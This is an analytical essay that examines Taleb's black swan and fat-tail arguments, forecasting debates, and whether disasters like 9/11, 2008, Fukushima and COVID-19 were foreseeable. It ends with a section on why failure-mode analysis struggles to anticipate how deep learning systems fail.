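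Taleb's case for distrusting estimates in the fourth quadrant starts from how much data they need. To estimate the frequency of an event that occurs about once every 1,000 days, an observer may need 3,000 days of records, and for an event that occurs once every 5,000 days, she may need 15,000. Without records that long, she must extrapolate from a model, and so "the rarer the event, the more theory you need". In August 2007 a newspaper quoted a financial economist who was surprised by a run of events that should each have happened once in 10,000 years. That figure came from a model, since nobody has 10,000 years of market data, and the events were a good reason to doubt the model.

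The data may not be enough to determine which model to use, because several distributions can fit the same observations closely and still give very different probabilities for values outside the observed range. In the fourth quadrant, extreme events also do most of the damage, so we know least about the events for which errors do the most harm.

The argument is sound but limited, because some theories are good. Astronomers do not need a long record of asteroid strikes to calculate what a particular asteroid would do. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, use this example against people who want to wait for more data. An estimate that depends on theory is as reliable as the theory, and theories of financial markets are much less reliable than theories of orbits.

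Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex that distrust of theory can itself leave people exposed to rare events. Suppose you live in sunny California and a friend pays you $1 every day it stays dry, while you pay him $1,000 every day it rains. For months you will look clever to anyone who judges by results, but someone with a theory of the weather will see that you are going to lose.

Taleb could answer that the terms of the bet are enough to judge the risk. They show that the loss on one wet day cancels the gains from 1,000 dry days, even if you don't know how often it rains. This works when a contract states the possible loss. But nothing stated the turkey's possible loss, and only a theory about why people keep turkeys could have warned it.

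Taleb also assigns a quantity to Extremistan when he does not know enough about how it behaves. This may be prudent, but it means that some quantities are in the fourth quadrant because of ignorance rather than evidence, and these may turn out to vary only mildly.

### Black swans do not come from fat tails

Taleb says some readers misread *The Black Swan* as claiming that rare events happen more often than people think. If the tails of a bell curve grow fatter while its standard deviation stays the same, more observations fall close to the mean. Taleb puts the share within one standard deviation at between 75% and 95%, up from 68%. Moderately large deviations become less common, and the few very large ones become larger. The misreading is partly understandable, since a fat-tailed model does make a deviation of six standard deviations, for example, far more likely than the bell curve does.

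Taleb argues that black swans result from incomplete knowledge, and that fat tails only make their effects worse. Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on the observer. A market crash may be a grey swan to an analyst with a fat-tailed model and a black swan to a colleague who uses the bell curve. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book, Taleb says that looking for an "objective Black Swan" is the worst mistake a reader can make.

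Taleb's mathematics does not fully cover his main idea. To calculate with a fat tail, an analyst needs a quantity on a scale, such as a price or a number of deaths, and a distribution for it. She has already thought of the extreme values and regards them as possible, so they are known unknowns. The turkey's problem is different. Its data are meals, and slaughter is not an unusually large or small meal, so no exponent fitted to 1,000 feedings could have revealed it.

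Taleb makes two arguments, one about possibilities that people have missed and one about extreme values that they can't estimate. Both are reasons not to trust a calm record, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The figures for silver show that a familiar quantity can take extreme values, but not how often something happens that nobody had listed as a possibility.

Crooked Timber's *Black Swans, Fat Tails, and me* (2012) rejects the fat-tail approach. Its author does not regard big stock market crashes or bond defaults as tail events, because he doubts that they belong to any probability distribution. Taleb partly agrees. In his 2008 essay, he says that using a Pareto-like distribution does not commit him to believing the world really works that way. He uses it because he does not understand what generates the extremes and needs some tool for thinking about them.

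### What statisticians said

In 2007 *The American Statistician* published three responses to *The Black Swan* and a reply by Taleb. *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, on the MacTutor history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, gives extracts. The statisticians disliked his tone but agreed with much of the substance. Robert Lund accepted the central premise that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its mean. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought him "maybe 20 percent wrong" but believed that the errors led him to seriously overstate his case about statistical practice. He also accused Taleb of ignoring entire subfields.

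The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, applied Taleb's black swan argument to his own reasoning. They wrote that he had met some statisticians who ignored outliers and had concluded from this small, biased sample that all statisticians do.

Lund discussed one of Taleb's best examples, a Las Vegas casino whose largest losses had nothing to do with gambling. One came from the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund asked what the casino's model was supposed to describe and what the data represented. This is a fair defence of the model, since nobody expects calculations about card games to predict a kidnapping. But Taleb's complaint is mainly about managers who use those calculations to decide how much money the whole business should keep in reserve, and Lund's questions do little to defend them.

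Taleb's reply in the journal was much more modest than his book. He said he criticized statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances, and he praised its success with measurement errors, gambling and thermodynamics. In many psychology experiments, an outlier is one observation among many and does little harm. A year later, Taleb wrote that he had never disagreed with the statisticians who built the field, only with people who use their tools without understanding them. This is hard to reconcile with the book's prologue, where he calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud" and says that methods based on it reveal "close to nothing" about social life. The modest claim is easier to defend, and few of his critics in the journal would have objected to it.

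### Can extreme value theory measure the tails?

Extreme value theory, a field of statistics, addresses the problem that worries Taleb by describing the largest observations in large samples. Whatever the original distribution, the maximum tends to follow one of a few standard patterns, if it follows any. For normal data the pattern is a Gumbel distribution, and for fat-tailed data it is a Fréchet distribution, which has its own exponent. An analyst can fit the pattern to past extremes and extrapolate to larger ones. Dutch engineers use the theory to design dykes for floods higher than any on record.

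In *Extreme Value Theory*, an undated note subtitled "Fuhgetaboudit", Taleb accepts the mathematics but objects that nobody knows the exponent. The selection of his figures below gives the chance that the maximum exceeds a given level, with levels in units of the distribution's scale.

| Exponent | Maximum above 10 | Maximum above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 317 | 1 in 1,789 |
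| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

Taleb says that estimates of the exponent are often wrong by more than half a unit. If the best estimate is 2.5 and the true value is between 2 and 3, the chance of exceeding 20 is between 1 in 400 and 1 in 8,000.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the amount of data. If the tail is exactly Pareto, the standard error of the estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of extreme observations. An estimate of 2.5 from 25 extremes has a standard error of 0.5. With 625 extremes it falls to 0.1, and the range for the estimated probability of exceeding 20 narrows to between about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 2,400. That may be precise enough for designing a dyke, but few countries have had 25 financial crashes, and their economies have changed between crashes.

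Taleb has since become much friendlier to extreme value theory. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends calculating the mean from an estimate of the tail exponent, because this works better than averaging the sample. The exponent carries some information about extremes that have not yet occurred. In 2020 Taleb and colleagues called the theory more rigorous than forecasting tournaments. They cited a study in which Cirillo and Taleb had used it to estimate an exponent below 1 for pandemic deaths.

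Taken literally, an exponent below 1 implies an infinite expected number of deaths. The true average must be finite because no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Taleb has worked on corrections for such limits. The estimate still shows that the average death toll of past pandemics is a poor guide to how many people the next one will kill.

The two positions are partly compatible. An analyst can estimate the exponent from far fewer observations than the mean, yet a small error in it still changes the probability of a distant extreme by a factor of several. Extreme value theory therefore weakens Taleb's claim that statistics fails in the fourth quadrant, at least for quantities with a long and stable record. It doesn't protect against kinds of events that differ from those in the record. Engineers can use a record of sea levels to decide how high to build a dyke, but not to foresee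 that burrowing animals may weaken it.

### Can anyone prove Taleb wrong?

Parts of Taleb's case are easy to test. If daily price changes had followed the bell curve, the kurtosis figures would have shown it. He reports that none of the 40,000 securities he examined appeared to have thin tails. But fat tails are easier to detect than thin ones. On 12 August 2019, the Argentine stock market fell so far that analysts had to revise their view of its tails at once. No run of quiet days could have changed their view as quickly in the other direction. Taleb regards this asymmetry as a fact about evidence, as in the old example of the swans. He is right, but it also means that someone who calls a quiet market fat-tailed runs little risk of being refuted.

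Taleb's psychological claim, that almost everybody underestimates the chance of an extreme event, is harder to test. Advisor Perspectives (2024), a publication for financial advisers, accepts that most distributions have fat tails but calls this claim "highly debatable and almost impossible to test". One possible test uses put options, contracts that pay out if a price falls below a set level. If investors underestimate the chance of a crash, options that pay only after a very large fall should be too cheap, and people who keep buying them should profit in the long run. But such options seldom pay, so by Taleb's own arithmetic about sample sizes, even decades of results may include too few crashes to settle the matter.

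Taleb advises an investment firm that sells protection against crashes. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) challenged him to be open about how well the firm's strategy had performed. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answered in *The Probability Conflation* that the audited returns were available to qualified investors, but that a single track record could not support a general claim. This argument is consistent with everything else Taleb has written, but it also rules out one of the few tests a sceptic might propose.

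Research on other kinds of judgement only partly supports Taleb's psychological claim. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, as Taleb would expect. But they were especially prone to false positives. They were too ready to believe that something was true or would happen, which is a different mistake from overlooking an extreme event.

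The boldest claims in the prologue are the hardest to test. Taleb writes that a small number of black swans "explain almost everything in our world" and that their effect has been increasing since the end of the last ice age. It is unclear how anyone would count black swans, since people identify them only afterwards and whether an event is one depends on the observer. Taleb's examples do not settle the question, because, as he says in the same prologue, a series of anecdotes chosen to fit a story is not evidence.

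### Forecasts and exposure

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has led the most direct challenge to Taleb's pessimism about prediction. In tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, his team asked volunteers for probabilities on questions that would soon have a clear answer, such as whether a government would fall within the year. Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Tetlock and colleagues report that, over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and control groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

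In 2020 Taleb and colleagues called research on forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" because it treats yes-or-no forecasts as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that this had never been the aim. The organizers had chosen events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues also pointed out that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used the same scoring, when the results showed that political experts were bad forecasters. Taleb's praise may be consistent with his criticism, because failure at easy questions is stronger evidence of how someone would do on hard ones than success is.

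Taleb's main reply is that a forecast differs from an exposure, the amount that a person stands to gain or lose. A trader may think that a market will probably rise and still bet on a fall. If the market has a 90% chance of gaining 1% and a 10% chance of losing 20%, a forecast that it will rise would be right nine times out of ten, but investors who acted on it would lose an average of 1.1% each time.

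Taleb and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let P_K be the probability that a loss X exceeds a threshold K, and let G_K be the contribution that losses above K make to the expected loss. Then

G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term treats every loss above the threshold as exactly K, and the integral adds the expected amount by which losses exceed K. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1.16 and a threshold of 10, P_K is about 6.9%, so the first term is about 0.7. The integral is about 4.3. Most of the expected loss from events above the threshold therefore comes from how far losses exceed K, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out.

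Suppose that a second kind of loss also has a 6.9% chance of exceeding 10, but has an exponent of 2 above that point. Losses above 10 then average 20 instead of 72.5, and G_K is about 1.4 instead of 5.0. A forecaster who gives 6.9% in both cases is correct, but an insurer who charged the same premium for both would soon be in financial trouble.

This is a good argument against judging a risk by one probability, but a weaker one against forecasting. The integral in Taleb's formula adds up the probabilities of exceeding every higher threshold, and each of these can be forecast as a yes-or-no question. Someone who could forecast the chances of losses above 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would know a lot about the expected loss. But the highest thresholds matter most and have the least data. Taleb and Tetlock disagree mainly about whether forecasting skill extends to those thresholds.

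Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say that nobody has found how rare events must be for this to happen. Tetlock's group has since turned to questions about rare events, and the publications listed by Tetlock (2025) include the first results of a tournament on existential risks.

They also argue that Taleb himself needs probabilities. He recommends precaution against some catastrophes but concedes that there are "frivolous risk claims", and he limits his advice to systemic risks that can multiply, as a contagious disease does. But people can tell a frightening story of that kind about almost any new technology. Anyone who dismisses some of these stories as far-fetched is judging their probability, even without giving a number. Taleb's distinction between forecasts and exposure doesn't remove the need for that judgement,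 but it does show that the judgement can be rough when the possible loss is very large.

Rough judgements are also very hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of thirty years passing without a catastrophe is about 74% if the first forecaster is right and about 97% if the second is. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the second forecaster only slightly, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

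## Were the famous black swans unforeseeable?

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the chance of one, but after a catastrophe, investigators can search old files to see whether anybody had thought of it. They have done this for the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the COVID-19 pandemic, all of which people have called black swans. There were warnings in every case, though they varied greatly in how specific they were and how easy they would have been to act on.

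### The September 11 attacks

In July 1995 US intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the country. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. In August 1998 the agencies received a report that a Libyan group wanted to attack the World Trade Center with a plane, and a month later they received another about a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. They could not confirm either report.

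The most exact warning came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, FAA intelligence analysts reviewed the hijacking threat from Osama bin Laden in August 1999 and included a "suicide hijacking operation" among their main scenarios. They judged it unlikely because they assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide hijacking would give them no chance to do so.

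None of these warnings gave a date or a flight. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. Military planners considered having a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon in an exercise about a war in Korea, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction. A week before the attacks, when Clarke urged a colleague to imagine the day after a strike, even he wrote of hundreds of Americans dead, not thousands.

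The commission was more critical of what happened after people had imagined such an attack. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed a procedure for avoiding surprise, which was to work out how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would give the plan away, look for those signs, and prepare defences. Nobody had applied it to aircraft as weapons. Suspected terrorists learning to fly airliners would have been an obvious sign. In late August 2001 the director of central intelligence received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested because of his behaviour at a Minnesota flight school. The briefing had no effect on warnings because nobody had set up the warning system to look for such signs.

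The FAA could also have strengthened cockpit doors without knowing which of the many reports was true. It is less clear that better policy towards al-Qaeda would have prevented the attacks. Clarke admitted that his advice would not have, even if the government had adopted it at once.

### The 2008 financial crisis

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a paper to a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial managers had an incentive to take risks that seldom went wrong but did great damage when they did. He added that if banks lost confidence in one another, they could stop lending to each other and a full-blown crisis could follow. This describes the mechanism of the 2008 crisis well, though Rajan didn't predict when it would happen. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the meeting that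 he found the paper's premise misguided.

Other economists had warned about house prices. Dean Baker called the American housing market a bubble in 2002, and prices then rose for about four more years. A bank that stopped lending in 2002 would have lost business to its rivals throughout those years, and its managers might well have lost their jobs before prices fell.

Some people in the industry saw no danger. Joseph Cassano ran the part of the insurer AIG that sold protection against losses on mortgage investments. In August 2007 he told investors it was hard to see any realistic scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on those contracts. Thirteen months later the US government rescued AIG. The official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, but only six of its ten members signed that conclusion. The other four disagreed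 with them about the causes.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a wave about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant was prepared for waves of at most 5.7 metres. Its designers had worked from the tsunami that an earthquake in Chile sent across the Pacific in 1960. PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* (2012), a summary of research by the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, describes two much larger tsunamis that had already struck the same region. One reached 4 kilometres inland in 869, and the other, in 1611, had an estimated maximum height of about 20 metres.

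Two such waves in the eleven centuries before the plant opened is an average of one every 550 years, which gives a chance of about 7% over forty years of operation. This estimate is crude, because old records are incomplete and a wave that reached 20 metres somewhere along the coast would not necessarily have reached 20 metres at the plant. But even a 0.7% chance would be high for an event that could melt reactor cores.

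More specific warnings came later. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* reports a suggestion at a 2007 meeting of Japanese engineering geologists that the earthquake of 869 might have been around magnitude 9. In 2008 engineers working for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked outside civil engineers to review them, but had built no new defences by the time the tsunami struck.

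TEPCO said after the Fukushima accident that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, NAIIC, rejected this and called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's finding that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports that the commission blamed the delay on collusion between the company, the regulators and the government.

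Japanese courts have been more cautious about whether the accident could have been prevented. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) notes. In September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected another claim against the state, on the grounds that regulation could hardly have averted the accident, as 张 reported for Xinhua in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). The same court ordered TEPCO to compensate some of the plaintiffs, but Japanese nuclear operators are liable regardless of fault. A danger can be foreseeable even if the obvious defence would have failed. A sea wall built for the predicted wave might not have stopped the real one, though watertight rooms for the backup generators might have helped in both cases.

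### COVID-19

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases as a catch-all for any serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Doctors in Wuhan saw the first known cases of COVID-19 about three months later.

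Governments had planned for pandemics, but often for the wrong kind. Britain's 2017 public risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and up to 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had thought too little about how to stop a disease from spreading.

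Taleb objected when people called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan. He called it a white swan, meaning something that was bound to happen eventually. He had written in 2007 that he could see a strange virus spreading across the planet, and in January 2020 he and two colleagues called for early limits on travel. His objection fits his remark, quoted by the risk managers' association GARP, that "a black swan is about unknown unknowns". But by his own account, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so a pandemic that epidemiologists expected could still be one for a restaurant owner who had never thought about pandemics and was ruined by it. Taleb's objection is strongest when applied to governments, which were responsible for listening to epidemiologists.

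### Whose black swans were they?

Whether a black swan was foreseeable depends on the observer, so each case needs a named observer. In the six-cell table, cell 1 holds real possibilities that the observer has accepted as possible, cell 3 holds those she has wrongly ruled out, and cell 5 holds those she has never imagined.

| Observer | Possibility | What the observer made of it | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
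| FAA analysts, August 1999 | A suicide hijacking | Listed it and judged it unlikely | 1 |
| Joseph Cassano, August 2007 | Losses on AIG's mortgage contracts | Could see no realistic way for them to happen | 3 |
| TEPCO managers, 2008 | A 15.7-metre tsunami | Doubted the figure and ordered a review | 1 |
| British risk assessors, 2017 | A new disease other than influenza that kills over 100,000 people | Put the worst reasonable case at 100 deaths | 3, or 1 if they thought it merely very unlikely |

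By this test, the tsunami was not a black swan for TEPCO's managers, but the losses were one for Cassano. Nobody in the table belongs in cell 5, partly because investigators rely on documents, and a possibility that nobody imagined leaves none. Official inquiries are therefore much better at finding neglected warnings than real failures of imagination. At most, they can find that a possibility was left out. In 1996, a presidential commission on aviation security consulted the available experts and published a report that did not mention suicide hijackings. Its members may never have thought of them, or may have considered and dismissed them.

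In Stanford University's *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), Paté-Cornell argues that events nobody could have imagined are extremely rare. She gives the AIDS virus as one of the few, so it is an example for cell 5.

### What could a planner have done with the theories?

Several writers have proposed other ways to think about such disasters. Their advice is easiest to compare when applied to a hypothetical TEPCO manager in 2008 who has just received the 15.7-metre figure.

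*On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A black swan involves a phenomenon that people don't understand or don't know exists. In a perfect storm, known events coincide. Analysts can estimate the chance of a perfect storm even without statistics for the whole disaster, by breaking the system into parts and examining how each could fail, looking especially for anything that could make several fail together.

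Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start in 1% of power cuts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 power cut in 10,000. But if 1% of power cuts come with a flood that disables both generators, both fail in slightly over 1 in 100. Paté-Cornell would have told the manager to include the tsunami in a calculation like this one. For dangers that nobody has seen before, she recommends watching for odd signals and near misses and responding quickly. American health officials first noticed AIDS this way in 1981, through a cluster of rare pneumonias in Los Angeles.

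In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) uses a wider definition, which counts an extreme event as a black swan if it is surprising relative to someone's knowledge. The event may be unknown to everybody, known to others but not to the people assessing the risk, or something they consider so improbable that they do not believe it will occur. The second category is the most useful in practice, because a manager can find out what experts such as geologists know. The September 11 attacks also fit the second category, since FBI agents in Arizona had reported in July 2001 on possible terrorists' interest in flight training.

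A drawback of Aven's definition is that it includes events that somebody considered possible but very unlikely, which Faulkner and colleagues would put in cell 1. Flage and Aven (2015), in *Emerging risk*, separate black swans from emerging risks, which they link to known unknowns, but they still count some events that people knew about as black swans. Critics want to keep the term for complete surprises and think the wider use leads to poor risk management.

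Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks many crises are not black swans. If a Pareto distribution describes events of every size, the same process produces the small and large ones, and nothing shows in advance that an event will be huge. But Sornette argues that the largest events are often bigger than even a fat-tailed distribution would predict. He calls them dragon kings and thinks they have their own causes, such as feedback that accelerates a change. Those causes may leave signs beforehand.

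In a housing bubble, for example, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster. Suppose prices double in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on. The intervals add up to eight years, so this growth cannot last beyond the eighth year, whatever ends it. An analyst who fits such a curve to real prices can estimate when the boom must stop. That estimate would have been useful to a bank regulator in 2005, although a bubble can burst early and the estimated date can shift with new data. The method would have helped the TEPCO manager little, because seismologists have no reliable signs that a great earthquake is about to happen.

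The policy analyst Michele Wucker uses the term "gray rhino" for a threat that is highly probable, would do great harm, and is being neglected although everyone can see it. A pandemic fits well, since another was bound to come. A wave with a 7% chance in forty years is not highly probable, but Wucker's main point still applies to TEPCO, where the manager needed a decision more than another study. Her account is weaker on how to choose among threats. A government faces dozens of visible dangers and cannot give them all the same attention, and a threat is much easier to pick out after it has struck.

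### How much does hindsight change?

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. In one experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), 100 students in Jerusalem read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then gave a probability for each of four possible endings. Fischhoff did not tell a fifth of them how the war ended. He told each of the others that one of the four endings had happened, which was false for most of them.

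| Ending | Average probability from students who were told no ending | From students who were told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every ending seemed more likely to the students who thought it had happened. Across all of Fischhoff's stories, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Students in another group rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale, and their ratings also differed depending on which ending they believed. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had.

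In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) reports a very close replication with 890 people that again found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one more failed replication. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms.

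The hindsight bias is probably real, since psychologists have found it in many other settings, but its size seems to vary a good deal. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff (2025) adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, and that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better.

Taleb's third condition, that people explain a black swan afterwards as if it had been predictable, therefore has some experimental support. But it does little to distinguish black swans from other events. The students in Fischhoff's experiment judged even a made-up ending to an obscure colonial war more predictable once they believed it had happened.

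### The label as an excuse

Paté-Cornell complains that people in government and industry use talk of black swans and perfect storms as an excuse to wait for an accident before managing the risk. According to *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011), for example, defenders of nuclear power called the core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima black swans, meaning extremely unlikely events in the tail of a distribution. But an event in the tail of a known distribution is at most a grey swan, and after the core melts of 1979 and 1986, nobody in the industry could reasonably have failed to consider a third.

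The usual defence is that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The 9/11 Commission began a chapter of its report with this point, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Courts have the same difficulty, because liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. If judges exaggerate what was foreseeable, doctors and officials may protect themselves with expensive precautions that help nobody.

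But the FAA's scenario dates from 1999 and TEPCO's calculation from 2008, before the disasters. Hindsight can still distort which documents we quote and how much weight we think they deserved, so it matters how many other warnings people had to assess at the time. Clarke's colleagues had to sort through tens of thousands of reports, nearly all of which came to nothing, so hindsight is a serious defence for them. It is a much weaker one for TEPCO's managers, who had a calculation by their own engineers of a wave nearly three times as high as their plant could withstand.

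The defence also works better for a failure to predict than for a failure to take cheap precautions. No one in 1999 could have picked out the flights of 11 September 2001, but a locked and strengthened cockpit door would have made sense against hijackers of any kind. Investigators could reduce the bias by copying Fischhoff's design. They would give outside experts the complete file as it stood before the accident, including false alarms, and ask what the experts would have done, without telling them what happened. That would be hard to arrange for a disaster everyone has heard of, but practical for the many smaller ones that never become famous.

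## Why can designers not list every way a deep learning system may fail?

Engineers have a standard way of looking for possible failures before an accident, called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They divide a machine into parts and ask how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the rest of the machine and how anyone would notice. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, the method comes from an American military procedure of 1949, and NASA later used it in the Apollo programme.

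The ministry gives an example for a ship's ballast tanks, which take in seawater through recesses in the hull called sea chests. If a sea chest is blocked, the tanks do not fill, and the ship becomes less stable. The crew would notice from the tank gauges and could clear the blockage with steam or use one of three other sea chests. The analyst rates how serious the blockage would be and goes on to the next failure, such as a leak.

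Designers can list the ways a sea chest may fail because somebody has decided what it is for. Once a function is fixed, there are only a few ways to fall short of it. A sea chest can let in too little water, let in debris, or let in water at the wrong time. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which does not apply to software, requires contractors to break a system down into its parts and state what counts as a failure for each specified output.

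*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits AI badly. FMEA relies on clear expectations of what each part does and on measured rates of random breakdown. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from its design. Neural networks add another difficulty because training sets their weights and no designer assigns a function to any unit. When a network mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, there is usually no broken part, and all the arithmetic may be correct.

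An analyst can still treat the whole network as one part. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this and reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. These cover a lot, but "improper input" is nearly a catch-all, and a doctor can't use it to predict which scans the model will misread. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA to a system that generates images from text, warns that the analysis is only as good as the analyst's map of the system. FMEA remains useful for the equipment around a network, such as sensors and power supplies.

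### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the training to read code, or the algorithm may be too complex even for experts with full access. A court can order a company to disclose its code, and an outsider can hire a programmer to read it, but neither remedy helps the designers of a neural network, who already have the code and the expertise to read it.

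In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that an expert would need to know the rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs and how the code carries out that rule. The expert would also need to know what happened on a particular run, with particular data and hardware. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the telescope's program.

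The designers of a neural network know the training procedure and can trace how every unit responded to a given photograph. But they don't know the rule that training produced, so they can't say which features of the photograph mattered or what change would have altered the answer. A complete record of how the network produced one output therefore does little to help them predict the next. Interpretability researchers try to recover such rules from the network's parameters.

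### More inputs than anyone can test

Without the rule, designers have to rely on tests. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000.

Most possible 1,000-token prompts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves far too many for designers to check. If just ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^1000 prompts, compared with only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

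A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system unpredictable. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Engineers can prove that it adds correctly without trying them all, because they know the rule it follows. Testers of a language model, by contrast, have to assume that if it handles one prompt well, it will handle similar prompts well too. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the testers don't know where it stops being true. A bank's chatbot might answer a question about overdrafts correctly in every test, then get it wrong when a customer asks the same question halfway through a long complaint about something else.

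### What training leaves open

Suppose a data table shows only that y is 0 when x is 0 and that y is 1 when x is 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly. If x is 10, however, the first gives 10 and the second gives 100, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. A network with billions of parameters can fit its training data in far more ways.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

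In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A designer might have expected the fall in accuracy, but the larger spread means that a list of failures compiled for one copy may not fit another. The designer also could not have used the ordinary test to pick the best copy for pixelated images, since scores on the two showed no clear relation.

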